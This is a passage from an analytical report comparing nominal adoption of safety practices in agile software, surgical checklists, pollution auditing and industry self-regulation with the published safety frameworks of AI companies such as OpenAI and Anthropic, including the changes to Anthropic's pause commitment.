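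Klünder and colleagues asked about departures from any official development process, not just Scrum, and 37% of their respondents said they deliberately departed from theirs. One described a clear policy–practice gap, admitting "We make appearances of following process and procedures", and blamed committees whose members don't have to deliver software. Most of the explanations were more ordinary, such as that a client wanted something different or that the company had written its process for much larger projects.

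The survey also asked respondents to rate, from 0 to 100, how well their mixture of methods served their goals. Those who departed from the official process gave an average rating of 63.5, and those who followed it gave 67.5. Respondents whose organisations had both planned their mixture and adjusted it with experience gave the highest ratings, averaging about 70, compared with about 65 for everyone else. Deliberate adaptation therefore appears to work better than ignoring the rules, but the differences are small, the respondents were judging their own methods, and a badly designed process may itself lead people to depart from it.

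Remote work is a more recent example. When teams moved online, they first tried to replace in-person contact with frequent video meetings, which proved disruptive. The experts in *A Delphi Study on the Adaptation of SCRUM Practices to Remote Work* (2025) adapted some of Scrum's meetings for remote work and added two optional ones. These findings are preliminary and rest on the experts' opinions.

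A visible part of a method can shrink because the method is working. *Leadership Gap in Agile Teams* (2018), an interview study, found that team members gradually took over some of the scrum master's tasks as they gained experience. An inspector with a checklist might mark such a team down for lacking a full-time scrum master, even though the team had learned to organise itself, as Scrum's designers wanted.

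### "You did it wrong"

Schwaber and Sutherland write in *The Scrum Guide* that Scrum "exists only in its entirety" and that a team using only parts of it isn't doing Scrum. Inventors may define their own method, but this definition offers an excuse for almost any failure, because hardly anyone follows all the rules. In *Dirty Rotten ScrumDrels* (Uncle Bob, 2008), Robert C. Martin, who signed the Agile Manifesto, insisted that Scrum "never will be the problem" and blamed programmers' laziness. The engineer David Rasch titled a 2025 conference talk *Scrum is not the problem; it's you*.

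Such defenders are sometimes right. Rasch quizzed his audience on supposed rules that the official guide doesn't contain, such as that everyone must have at least one task per sprint. But defenders who exclude the failures of partial Scrum must also exclude its successes, which leaves very little evidence for or against the method. Özkan and Özcan-Top have a similar problem. They report that most alterations had bad results and attribute this to "false tailoring", but they identify false tailoring partly by whether an alteration contradicts the official guide.

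The fault may also lie in the design. *On Blue Agile*, a critical essay, argues that Scrum works as intended and that its aims always differed from those of agile development. In *Flaccid Scrum* (2009), Fowler describes teams that adopt Scrum's practices, and maybe even its principles, but slow down because their code is a mess. Scrum deliberately prescribes no technical practices, such as refactoring (improving the structure of code without changing what it does), yet Jeffries says refactoring is "not optional" for success with Scrum. A team could therefore follow every rule and still fail, which is a means–ends gap. Fowler defends Scrum by noting that its leading advocates always say good technical practices are necessary, and that popular methods naturally have more failures.

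Jeffries's own account also makes it hard to blame only the users. If abuse is almost inevitable when ordinary managers adopt a method, anyone deciding whether to recommend the method should count that against it. Its designers could make it easier to test by stating in advance what benefit each part should produce. Researchers could then compare teams that use a given part with similar teams that don't.

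The designers don't agree on what following the method means. Schwaber and Sutherland call their framework "immutable", whereas Fowler thinks a team that never changes its process has missed the point. Jeffries concedes that the names Scrum and Agile may now be too diluted to be useful, though he is reluctant to give them up.

### How far the comparison applies to AI safety

The analogy with agile methods can suggest what to look for at AI companies, but it can't show how often it happens there. Its most useful suggestion, if Scrum is a guide, is that an AI company will keep its documents and job titles, and that the first thing it neglects will be laborious work such as attacking its own safeguards.

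The comparison is less conclusive about power. A rule that lets safety staff block a release takes power from executives, much as Scrum takes it from managers. Vague provisions on who can stop a release would fit Jeffries's account. But in the surveys, many software teams kept their authority. Executives at an AI company have more reason to resist than software managers do, because a blocked release can cost far more than a team's decision to postpone text-message reminders.

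Agile teams and AI companies differ most in the feedback they get. A hospital's receptionists will complain within two weeks if their appointment system doesn't work, but a weak safeguard against a rare catastrophe may look fine for years. Some feedback is slow in software too. James Shore, in *The Decline and Fall of Agile*, reports that companies called for help two or three years after adopting Scrum without good technical practices, when changes had become slow and expensive. If teams neglect work whose benefits take a few years to appear, AI companies might neglect safeguards whose benefits may never be visible. The quick feedback that AI companies do get can also push them toward weaker safeguards, because customers complain immediately when a filter blocks them, but nobody reports the attacks it prevents.

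The harm also falls on different people. A company that adopts Scrum only in name gets worse software and suffers much of the damage itself, so it has a reason to improve. An AI company might not bear most of the harm from a failed safeguard. But journalists, governments and researchers watch the leading AI companies closely, while almost nobody outside a software company cares about its retrospectives.

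The case for tailoring applies better to tests, which go out of date, than to a pause commitment, whose value depends on the company keeping it when it becomes inconvenient. An AI company also writes its own framework and can redefine the terms, whereas the inventors of Scrum may object when a software company misuses the word.

The excuse "you did it wrong" could do similar damage in AI safety if supporters of voluntary frameworks blame each failure on a company's poor execution and never question the approach. If most companies failed in the same way, it would be more reasonable to conclude that voluntary frameworks don't work well under commercial pressure.

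The Defense Innovation Board's questions are easy to adapt to AI companies. An auditor could ask what a company's last three rounds of safety tests changed, and who can delay a release without the chief executive's approval. A company whose process works should be able to answer with names and dates. If a company replies that no release has needed a delay, that may be true, but the auditor should then ask what test result would have caused one.

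## Trials and statistical studies from medicine, pollution control and industry

Hospitals count deaths and regulators measure smoke, so researchers in these fields can compare how much harm occurs when people carry out a safety practice in full and when they adopt it in name only. Researchers studying Scrum could not make this comparison.

### The surgical checklist

In 2008 the World Health Organization (WHO) introduced a 19-item checklist for surgery. The operating team stops three times to go through it aloud. Before the anaesthetic, a nurse and an anaesthetist confirm the patient's identity, the operation and any allergies. Before the first incision, everyone gives their name and role, the surgeon describes what could go wrong, and the team confirms that the patient has had any necessary antibiotics within the past hour. Before the patient leaves the room, a nurse confirms that the count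 of needles and sponges is complete, and the team discusses the patient's recovery. The checklist's designers wanted it to make people talk to one another and take the same basic precautions every time.

Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, tested the checklist in eight hospitals, from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania. They followed 3,733 patients before the hospitals introduced it and 3,955 afterwards. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share of patients with a major complication fell from 11.0% to 7.0%. Each hospital had a local project leader and the support of its management, and the researchers visited every site. Still, only 57% of patients received all six of the basic precautions the researchers tracked, up from 34% before the checklist.

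Complications fell by about the same amount at two of the hospitals, although only one of them began taking the precautions more often. At the first, teams took all six precautions for 94% of patients both before and after the checklist was introduced, and complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. At the second, the share of patients who received all six rose from 47% to 92%, and complications fell from 12.4% to 8.0%. The benefit may have come from the introductions and briefings, which the researchers could not measure. The study had no comparison hospitals, so the benefit may also have come from something unrelated to the checklist. People often work more carefully when they know they are being studied. Results were much the same whether or not an observer was in the room, but the staff knew about the project throughout.

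To deal with part of this problem, Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues (2015), in *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes*, introduced the checklist to five surgical departments at two Norwegian hospitals, one department at a time and in random order. In this design, called a stepped-wedge trial, the departments still waiting for the checklist show whether results are improving anyway. Where teams completed all three parts of the checklist, complications fell from 19.9% of operations to 11.5%. Deaths among these patients fell from 1.6% to 1.0%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

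*Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 checklist studies, objects that the trial excluded operations in which staff didn't complete the checklist, about a quarter of those after its introduction. This is true of the headline figure, but Haugen and colleagues also give a complication rate of 12.4% for all operations after the introduction, whether or not staff completed the checklist, and this fairer comparison still shows a large improvement. The trial also randomised only five departments, which is a harder weakness to resolve. Orthopaedic operations made up 33% of the comparison group but 55% of the operations with a full checklist, so the researchers had to correct for the difference statistically. They also treated each operation as independent evidence, although operations in one department share surgeons and habits, so the result is probably less certain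 than it looks.

Ontario then tested the checklist on a much larger scale. The province's health ministry announced that it would publish how often each hospital used a checklist from July 2010, and more than a third of the hospitals studied began using one in April 2010. Hospitals reported using it for 92% of operations that spring and at least 98% afterwards. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared three months before the checklist's introduction with three months after it at each of 101 hospitals.

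| Study | Setting | Operations or patients, before and after | Deaths | Complications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haynes and colleagues | 8 hospitals in 8 countries | 3,733 and 3,955 | 1.5% to 0.8% | 11.0% to 7.0% |
| Haugen and colleagues | 5 departments in 2 Norwegian hospitals | 2,212 and 3,083 | 1.6% to 1.0% (full checklist only) | 19.9% to 12.4% |
| Urbach and colleagues | 101 hospitals in Ontario | 109,341 and 106,370 | 0.71% to 0.65% | 3.86% to 3.82% |

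Ontario's figures are compatible with anything from a fifth fewer deaths to slightly more, so the checklist may have had some effect. But they rule out, for these hospitals, the near-halving of deaths found in the original study.

### Recorded and actual use

The simplest explanation is that many teams in Ontario filled in the form without having the conversation. Urbach and colleagues accept that poor use of the form may explain their result. Lucian Leape of the Harvard School of Public Health, who wrote an editorial on the study, doubted the hospitals' self-reported compliance figures (*Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely*, The Hospitalist).

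*Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?* compared patients' records with video of 45 gynaecological operations in one operating room in 2021. According to the records, teams had completed 89% of the checklist's items, but the video showed them completing 47%. Teams stopped for the first two parts of the checklist at every operation and for the last part at 80% of them, so an inspector who checked only whether they had stopped would have given them an excellent mark. A study of one operating room can't establish how common this is. Hospitals in Colorado reported that the checklist was standard practice, but *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado* (Biffl, Gallagher and colleagues, 2015) found compliance suboptimal across 854 observed operations at ten hospitals there.

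England and Wales made the surgical checklist compulsory in 2009. In *Surgical Checklist Implementation Project*, Mayer, Sevdalis and colleagues followed 6,714 patients at five English hospitals and found that teams completed at least one of the checklist's three parts in 96.7% of cases, but all three in only 62.1%. Teams left out the last part most often, in just over a third of cases. By then the anaesthetist wants to wake the patient, and the surgeon and nurses want to prepare for the next one, so the researchers suspect that staff see the last part as a luxury.

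Nobody made such observations in the Ontario study, and its data can't replace them. Every hospital reported compliance of 98% or more, so the figures can't show which hospitals used the checklist properly. Urbach and colleagues tried the date of adoption as a substitute, assuming that hospitals which started early were more enthusiastic, but the early starters did no better than the late ones.

### Does a half-finished checklist cost lives?

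A Dutch study seems to show that the benefit of a surgical safety checklist depends on completing it. Van Klei, Hoff and colleagues (2012) examined the records of 25,513 adults who had surgery at a university hospital. After adjustment for differences between patients, the odds of death were 15% lower after the hospital introduced the checklist than before. The odds were 56% lower for patients whose teams completed the checklist in full. They were 9% higher for patients with a partly completed checklist and 16% higher for those with none, though both increases could be due to chance. According to Urbach and colleagues, teams at this hospital fully completed the checklist for only 39% of operations.

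These figures can mislead, because teams don't choose at random which checklists to finish. Fox News' *Study surgery checklist works but benefits vary* notes that critically ill patients who needed emergency surgery were less likely to get a completed one. Suppose, for example, that a checklist has no effect, and that a hospital treats 500 routine patients, of whom 1% die, and 500 emergency patients, of whom 5% die. Staff finish the checklist for 400 of the routine patients but only 100 of the emergency patients. About 9 of the 500 patients with a finished checklist will die, compared with about 21 of the 500 without one, so the checklist will appear to have cut deaths by more than half even though it did nothing.

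Van Klei and colleagues adjusted for illness and type of surgery, which reduces this bias. The adjustment can't remove the bias if surgeons notice signs of trouble in a patient that the hospital's database doesn't record. The 15% figure is more trustworthy because it covers every patient, however much of the form the team completed, although other improvements at the hospital could have contributed to it.

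The English results have the same weakness. Mayer and colleagues found complications in 9.7% of patients whose teams completed all three parts of the checklist and in 16.9% of those whose teams completed none. They think the last part is especially valuable, since complications were about four percentage points lower when teams completed all three parts than when they completed only the first two. But teams do the last part after the surgeon has finished operating. If a patient is bleeding badly, the team may have no time for a closing discussion, in which case the complication caused the incomplete checklist.

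Haugen, Wæhle and colleagues' *Causal Analysis of World Health Organization's Surgical Safety Checklist Implementation Quality* (2019) suggests that something besides the checklist was also improving in three departments from the Norwegian trial. Infections fell from 7.4% of operations to 3.3% where teams used the full checklist, and to 3.9% where they used no part of it. Teams that used no part of it gave antibiotics before the incision less often than teams had before the trial, so better timing of antibiotics can't explain their lower infection rate. Respiratory complications, however, more than halved with the full checklist and hardly changed without it. The group without a checklist was small, with only ten infections among 256 operations.

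Ontario's deaths may have fallen so little partly because many of the operations were low-risk. About 61% didn't require an overnight stay and a fifth were on eyes, so the checklist had few deaths to prevent. This explains why the fall was small in absolute terms, but not why it was small in proportion. Among Ontario's inpatients, the death rate before the checklist was 1.71%, slightly above the rate in the original eight hospitals, and it fell only to 1.58%. Among emergency patients it fell from 4.51% to 4.12%. Both falls were proportionally much smaller than the one in the original hospitals.

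Scotland had more success with a national programme. The review *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* describes a study of more than five million hospital admissions between 2000 and 2014. Deaths after surgery fell by 36.6% in relative terms with the introduction of the checklist, and patients who didn't have surgery showed no such improvement. Scotland introduced the checklist within a wider safety programme, so the checklist may explain only part of the fall.

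Poor use probably explains some of Ontario's disappointing result. The hospitals that did better had help using the checklist. In Norway, members of the project team advised staff in the operating rooms and posted compliance rates on the walls outside. Ontario required no team training, although nearly all its hospitals reported some educational programme. But the comparisons between full and partial checklists exaggerate the harm from poor use, and the early studies probably exaggerate the benefit of good use. A hospital might reasonably expect a modest improvement if it took the checklist seriously, and very little if it only ticked the boxes.

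### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The evidence on auditors is stronger, because researchers randomly assigned the auditors' incentives. The Indian state of Gujarat required many polluting plants to hire private auditors, who measured emissions and reported them to the state's regulator. Each plant chose its auditor, negotiated the fee and paid it, so an auditor who reported a violation could expect to lose the customer.

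*Truth-telling by Third Party Auditors and The Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year trial with the regulator and 473 plants. About half the plants kept the old system. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random, so that a plant could no longer choose a lenient one, and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers revisited a random sample of the plants soon after the audits and measured the same pollutants at the same places. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings agreed with the engineers'.

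Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in their smoke. The independent measurements put the true share at 59%. The auditors' readings were bunched just below the limit. Carelessness would have produced errors in both directions, so the auditors were apparently writing down whatever number would pass.

Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report that a plant complied when it didn't. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time became more honest only at the plants with the new rules, so the difference came from their incentives, not from their skill or character. Average emissions at those plants then fell by about a fifth of a standard deviation (a measure of how much plants differ from one another), and the worst polluters made most of the reduction. These plants had reason to worry about an honest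 report because the regulator could close them or cut off their water and electricity.

The trial can't show which of the changes mattered most, because the researchers made them together. Independent payment might achieve little if nobody repeats the auditors' measurements, and even repeated measurements might not help much if the plant can still replace an auditor it dislikes. *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*, a brief from 3ie, an organisation that advocates impact evaluations, describes how the researchers promoted their findings within Indian government agencies. Gujarat's regulator began to assign auditors at random in 2015.

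A larger but less rigorous study, *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016), analysed nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions in factories that supply international brands. Audit teams reported fewer violations when one of their members had audited the factory before, and more when they had better training. The auditors were not assigned at random, so some factories may have kept the same auditor because they had few violations. Still, the pattern suggests that familiarity can make auditors more lenient even without a bribe.

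### Whether inspections work

Governments could also respond to false reports by sending their own inspectors more often, but this improved compliance only slightly in a related trial in Gujarat. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2018) describes the trial, which doubled the rate of government inspections for a random group of plants. The extra inspectors visited plants chosen at random, whereas the regulator normally concentrated on those it suspected of being the dirtiest. Random assignment had stopped plants from picking a friendly auditor in the audit trial, but here it sent inspectors to plants where there was little to find. The researchers estimate that an inspection the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as a random one.

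Random safety inspections reduced injuries in California, according to *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012). The state's workplace safety agency chose some companies in dangerous industries at random, which created a natural experiment. The researchers compared 409 inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not picked. Injury rates fell by 9.4% at the inspected workplaces relative to the others, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. The researchers found no sign that the inspected companies lost sales or jobs.

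The two trials differ in many ways, so any explanation of the contrast is tentative. California's agency chose workplaces to inspect at random from dangerous industries, where an inspector could expect to find something to correct. Injuries also cost an employer money in insurance and lost work, while a plant in Gujarat that cut its emissions mostly benefited its neighbours.

### Industry codes and certificates

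Companies often offer to regulate themselves before a government does. After a leak from a pesticide plant at Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, the American chemical industry's trade association responded at the end of the decade with a programme called Responsible Care. Members promised to follow codes on matters such as pollution prevention and plant safety. In its early years the programme had no outside checks and no explicit penalties for members that ignored it.

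King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, used government data on toxic emissions from more than 3,000 plants between 1987 and 1996 to compare members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, with other chemical companies. Companies that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to join, and after joining they improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions. The comparison is imperfect because companies chose whether to join, and members may have had older plants or harder problems. But heavier polluters should also have had more room to improve.

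Later research found mixed results. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) published two studies of the programme that tried to correct for companies' choice to join. *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* estimated that membership raised a plant's pollution, weighted by toxicity, by about 16% relative to similar plants outside the programme. *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* estimated that membership cut accidents by more than two-thirds. The programme seems to have reduced accidents but not pollution, even though enforcement was weak for both. Perhaps members took seriously the parts of the code that protected themselves, since an explosion destroys the company's own plant and injures its own workers, whereas routine emissions mostly affect other people.

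A certificate adds the outside check that Responsible Care lacked, but it doesn't guarantee that a company uses the certified system. ISO 9000 is an international standard for managing quality, and a company must pass an external audit to get the certificate. Christmann and Taylor (2006), in *Firm Self-Regulation Through International Certifiable Standards*, surveyed certified companies in China. Some followed the standard in their daily work, while others complied much less fully, so a buyer could learn little from the certificate alone. Compliance was better where customers cared about the standard, monitored the company and seemed likely to punish failures. The survey relied on managers' descriptions of their own companies, which probably understate how many were only pretending to comply.

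Short and Toffel (2010) studied when industrial facilities keep a promise to police themselves. *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* uses data from 1993 to 2003 on American facilities subject to the Clean Air Act. Some had promised to look for their own violations and report them to the Environmental Protection Agency, which offered lower penalties in return. Facilities were more likely to keep this promise if regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and also if they had made it without an explicit threat of punishment. Those with poor compliance records were less likely to keep it.

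Surveillance and threats can attract different companies to self-policing. A facility already facing a penalty can promise reform in exchange for a lighter one, and then lose interest. One that volunteers without a specific threat is more likely to have wanted the system anyway, and regular inspection gives it a reason to keep the system running. The study is not an experiment, and regulators may watch some facilities closely for reasons that also affect how those facilities behave. Self-policing worked worst at the companies that most needed to change, which is the study's least encouraging finding for policymakers.

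### How far the evidence carries over to AI

The company's control over its inspectors is the best supported of the conditions that theory predicts will encourage empty adoption, because the Gujarat trial changed it at random. The video study and Ontario's near-perfect records give weaker support to the prediction about outsiders who see only documents. The research on Responsible Care and Chinese certificates fits the idea that companies pretend when the penalty is small, but in both cases other differences between companies could explain the results. The evidence on outside pressure is mixed. Short and Toffel found less follow-through among facilities that had acted under threat, but Ontario's early adopters, who presumably felt less pressure, did no better than the late ones. None of these studies tests what happens when AI makes paperwork almost effortless, or when several teams rely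 on one another's safeguards.

The greatest obstacle to applying these results to AI is the lack of outcomes to count. Nearly 1,500 patients died in the Ontario study, and that was still too few to distinguish a useful reduction in deaths from none. The catastrophes that safety frameworks address have not happened so far. A company can count more ordinary failures, such as the share of test attacks that get past its filter, and may learn something from them about the rare ones. But the Ontario hospitals also had a convenient figure to report, and it turned out to be a poor indicator of whether patients were safer.

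There are also too few AI companies to split into two groups for a trial. Duflo and colleagues had 473 plants to divide, but only twelve AI companies had published a safety framework by December 2025. A trial within one company would be easier. The company could follow the Norwegian design and add a new safeguard to its products in random order, as long as it was acceptable for some products to get the safeguard later. This could show whether the safeguard reduced everyday misuse, but probably not whether it would stop a skilled attacker who appears once in ten years.

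The finding about auditors should carry over better, at least for facts that a second person can check. An engineer can return to a chimney and repeat a measurement, so an auditor in Gujarat who misreported it risked exposure. An outside team can rerun a company's safety test on the same model, or look up who had access to its weights. But it would be much harder to catch an auditor who had approved a weak test, because experts still disagree about what to measure and what limit to set for many dangerous abilities in AI models. The engineers in Gujarat knew what to measure and what the legal limit was. Honest audits also led the dirtiest plants to change partly because the regulator could cut off their electricity, so they might have much less effect on an AI company that faced no comparable penalty.

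## What AI companies' safety frameworks say, and how the texts have changed

Safety frameworks are the easiest evidence to collect about AI companies' safety measures, because anyone can read them. The texts show what would count as a breach, and successive versions show which promises a company has added, narrowed or withdrawn, but they can't show how the company behaves.

### Twelve frameworks scored

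*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by researchers at the AI risk management organisation SaferAI, scores twelve frameworks on 65 criteria. The researchers adapted the criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power and weighted them by importance. A framework gets 0% on a criterion it never mentions and 50% if it covers the subject reasonably well but leaves important gaps. Firm promises score higher than phrases such as "we may consider".

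Anthropic came first with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI with 33%. The Canadian developer Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. The scores are low partly because the criteria describe an ideal from industries that have had decades to develop their practices. To estimate what is already possible in AI, SaferAI calculated a "peer ceiling", the score of an imaginary framework that copies the best existing provision on every criterion. The following invented example has three companies and two criteria of equal weight.

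| Framework | Testing | Auditing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 80% | 10% | 45% |
| Company B | 20% | 60% | 40% |
| Company C | 30% | 10% | 20% |
| Peer ceiling | 80% | 60% | 70% |

A framework that combined the best existing provision on each of the 65 criteria would score 54%, three times the median, so most companies could improve their frameworks a great deal using provisions that already exist. It is less certain that they could carry out the improved versions. For 16 of the criteria, the best provision comes from a company outside the five leading developers, and such a company may never have had to apply it to a dangerous model.

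The gap between typical and best provisions varies with the subject.

| Part of the framework | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Governance (who decides and who checks) | 20% | 75% |
| Safeguards and monitoring | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks and setting limits | 17% | 39% |

The widest gap is in governance. Immature science is a poor excuse for it, because banks and nuclear operators have had risk committees and internal auditors for decades. Eight of the twelve frameworks score zero for having an executive in charge of risk, and seven score zero for internal audit. None commits its company to letting outside evaluators report their findings without interference. G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, promises a yearly external audit. Anthropic promises a yearly outside review, but only of whether it followed its procedures.

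This fits the suspicion, drawn from agile methods, that organisations leave out the parts of a practice that take power away from managers. But ten of the frameworks explain at least moderately well how the company decides whether to go ahead with a model. A practice's absence from a framework is also only weak evidence that the company doesn't follow it. Amazon, for example, scored nothing for internal audit, but a company that large presumably has auditors that its framework doesn't mention.

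The ceiling for analysing risks is low for a different reason, which is that even the best frameworks are vague about them. None gives the probability of catastrophe that the company would accept. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, but gives no probability. Two of its managers could agree that such harm must be "unlikely" while one means a chance of 1 in 100 and the other 1 in a million. The frameworks are equally vague about how well safeguards must work. For example, no company promises that fewer than 1% of attacks will get past its filters.

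Pause commitments are mostly discretionary. The four best, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI, scored only 50% each. For example, xAI says it "may" temporarily shut down a system whose risks are "material and unjustifiable". The nine frameworks that METR counts as having conditions for halting deployment therefore include several that mention stopping without firmly promising it.

SaferAI acknowledges that its scores measure whether a provision is present, not its quality. A company could score well with a clearly defined threshold that is far too high, while one with strong safety practices but a terse framework would score badly. A company might also ignore its own detailed framework. SaferAI notes that xAI released Grok 4 without a system card after promising to share its test results. Meta scores one point higher than Google DeepMind in SaferAI's study, but AI Lab Watch, a scorecard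 that also considers other evidence, gives Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

SaferAI also had a stake in the results. It helped G42 write the framework that came third, and it took its criteria from an earlier paper whose lead author, Siméon Campos, also worked on this study. SaferAI disclosed its work for G42 and published its reasons for every score, so readers can check them.

### The charge of bad risk management

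Campos had made the underlying criticism in October 2023, a month after Anthropic published the first framework. His essay *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* argued that the new policies skipped basic steps. In established practice, a company decides how much risk is acceptable, estimates the risk it is creating, and shows that its safeguards bring that risk below the acceptable level. Anthropic had started from its models' abilities and a list of safeguards, without saying how much risk would remain. Campos thought this would let companies promise a lot and deliver little.

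Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, had defended the policies earlier that month in *RSPs are pauses done right*. He argued that anyone who wants a pause must have some idea of what should end it, and that a company can write that condition into its policy. Defenders can also point out that engineers estimate the risk of a reactor accident partly from records of how often pumps and valves fail. Nobody has such records for pandemics caused with the help of AI, so a company that put the risk at 1 in 100,000 would be making the number up.

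SaferAI partly accepts this second defence, suggesting that good methods for analysing AI risks may not exist yet. But a lack of data only excuses a company from estimating a risk. The company can still choose how much risk to accept, and say so at least roughly, before anyone knows how to measure it. Hubinger's defence was reasonable as long as the policies contained a pause, but Anthropic's policy no longer contains one.

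### What OpenAI's framework permits

Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, examined one framework closely instead of scoring many. They borrowed the idea of an affordance, an action that an object makes possible for a particular person. For example, a staircase affords climbing to an adult but not to a baby. In their scheme, a provision "demands" an action if nobody can avoid it and "requests" the action if somebody can. A provision may also "encourage", "discourage", "allow" or "refuse" an action.

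They applied this scheme to the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, asking what each provision meant for the chief executive, an internal group of safety advisers, and the board's safety committee. These are some of their classifications.

| Provision | Classification |
|---|---|
| Test for biological, chemical and cyber abilities and for AI self-improvement | Requests |
| Test for most other risks, such as misinformation | Allows |
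| The chief executive can decide without the advisers | Allows him to bypass risk evaluations |
| The advisers cannot hold up his decision | Refuses them the power to block |
| The board may reverse a decision | Requests |
| OpenAI drops the "low" and "medium" levels of danger | Encourages the release of "medium" models |

The paper found that the framework demands no safety measures and concluded that it guarantees none. The clauses don't justify a conclusion that strong. One reason the paper gives is that the framework is "materially nothing more than a PDF file", but by that standard no written rule, including a law, could demand anything. The paper also applies this standard inconsistently, because it classifies the advisers' lack of a veto as a refusal, which is as strong as a demand.

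Some of the other classifications are also doubtful. OpenAI dropped the two lower levels because it had never used them to make decisions. This allows the release of models at those levels but hardly encourages it. The framework covers few of the 24 risk categories that Coggins and colleagues considered, but a policy on catastrophes needn't cover some of the others, such as environmental harm and lower-quality jobs. OpenAI tested its o3 and o4-mini models for bias, deception and other problems outside the framework. Its chief executive left the board's safety committee in September 2024, although Coggins and colleagues report that he helps to lead it.

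Coggins and colleagues are more convincing on who can overrule whom. According to OpenAI's framework, the chief executive appoints the advisers, decides their resources, and may reject their advice or act without it. Only the board can stop him. SaferAI read the same provisions and gave OpenAI 90% for both its advisory group and its board oversight. The verdicts differ because SaferAI mainly asked whether suitable bodies existed and had clear duties, while Coggins and colleagues asked whether those bodies could prevent anything. Asking the second question is a better way to detect nominal adoption, since a company can appoint advisers without giving up any control.

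### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2026

METR, then called ARC Evals, proposed "responsible scaling policies" in September 2023, the same month Anthropic published the first one. METR's proposal amounted to five questions, which the table lists alongside Anthropic's answers.

| Question | Versions 1 and 2 (2023–2025) | Version 3 (since February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| When do current safeguards stop being enough? | At set capability thresholds | At revised thresholds, with a higher one for automated AI research |
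| What safeguards does the company then need? | Detailed for the next level, mostly undefined beyond it | Existing safeguards continue, and most stronger ones are recommendations to the whole industry |
| How will it notice dangerous abilities? | Full assessments every three months, later every six, or sooner if computing power grows fourfold | Tests, with a report on overall risk every three to six months |
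| Will it stop if safeguards aren't ready? | Yes, with an exception that grew in 2024 | It must delay only if it has a clear lead or if all close competitors have strong safeguards |
| How can others check? | A responsible executive, a channel for staff complaints and, later, a yearly review of procedures | The same, plus published risk reports, which outsiders must review in some cases |

Anthropic's promise to pause training weakened in stages. In the first version of its safety framework, Anthropic wrote that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures couldn't keep up, a passage quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Williams and Freund found only a narrow exception in that version, for an "extreme emergency" such as a reckless developer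 being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, in October 2024, extended the exception to cases where any competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still opened with the same headline promise of no dangerous models without adequate safeguards. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, but concedes that people could easily think the company had committed to pausing unilaterally, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

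Version 2.2 also narrowed the stricter security standard in the same month that Anthropic first applied it. Previously, the standard had to stop theft by all employees except highly sophisticated ones working under pressure from a foreign state. After the change, it did not have to stop theft by sophisticated employees, or by any employee under such pressure. Anthropic explained that the main biological danger was that many people might use an unguarded model, and that they were more likely to get one through a jailbreak than through theft. This explanation is incomplete, because a thief who published the weights would also give everyone an unguarded model.

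Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) removed the general promise to pause, citing a collective action problem. Anthropic argued that the total risk depends on every developer. If a careful company stops while careless ones continue, the careless ones determine how fast the technology advances, and the careful company can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic therefore separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. For instance, it moved security strong enough to resist theft by states to the list for the whole industry.

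In the accompanying announcement, Anthropic said the policy had pushed staff to build better filters against chemical and biological weapons, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted similar frameworks within months. But it said test results near the thresholds were too ambiguous to persuade other companies or governments to act, and American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth. It added that one company might be unable to build some future safeguards alone, citing a study by the research organisation RAND. The study found that its highest security level was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

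Anthropic already had competitors in 2023, so the collective action problem, though real, can't by itself explain why the company made the promise and later withdrew it. By its own account, Anthropic had become less hopeful that governments would help by the time the most expensive safeguards became necessary. That is a plausible reason for revising the policy, but it also means the original promise depended on political progress much more than its wording suggested.

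Version 3.0 still requires delay in two situations, both involving models that could greatly accelerate AI research or work of similar importance. In the first, Anthropic has such a model or will soon have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can show that the risk of catastrophe is under control. The policy therefore doesn't require delay when several companies are close together and even one of them is careless, which is the situation Anthropic says it fears.

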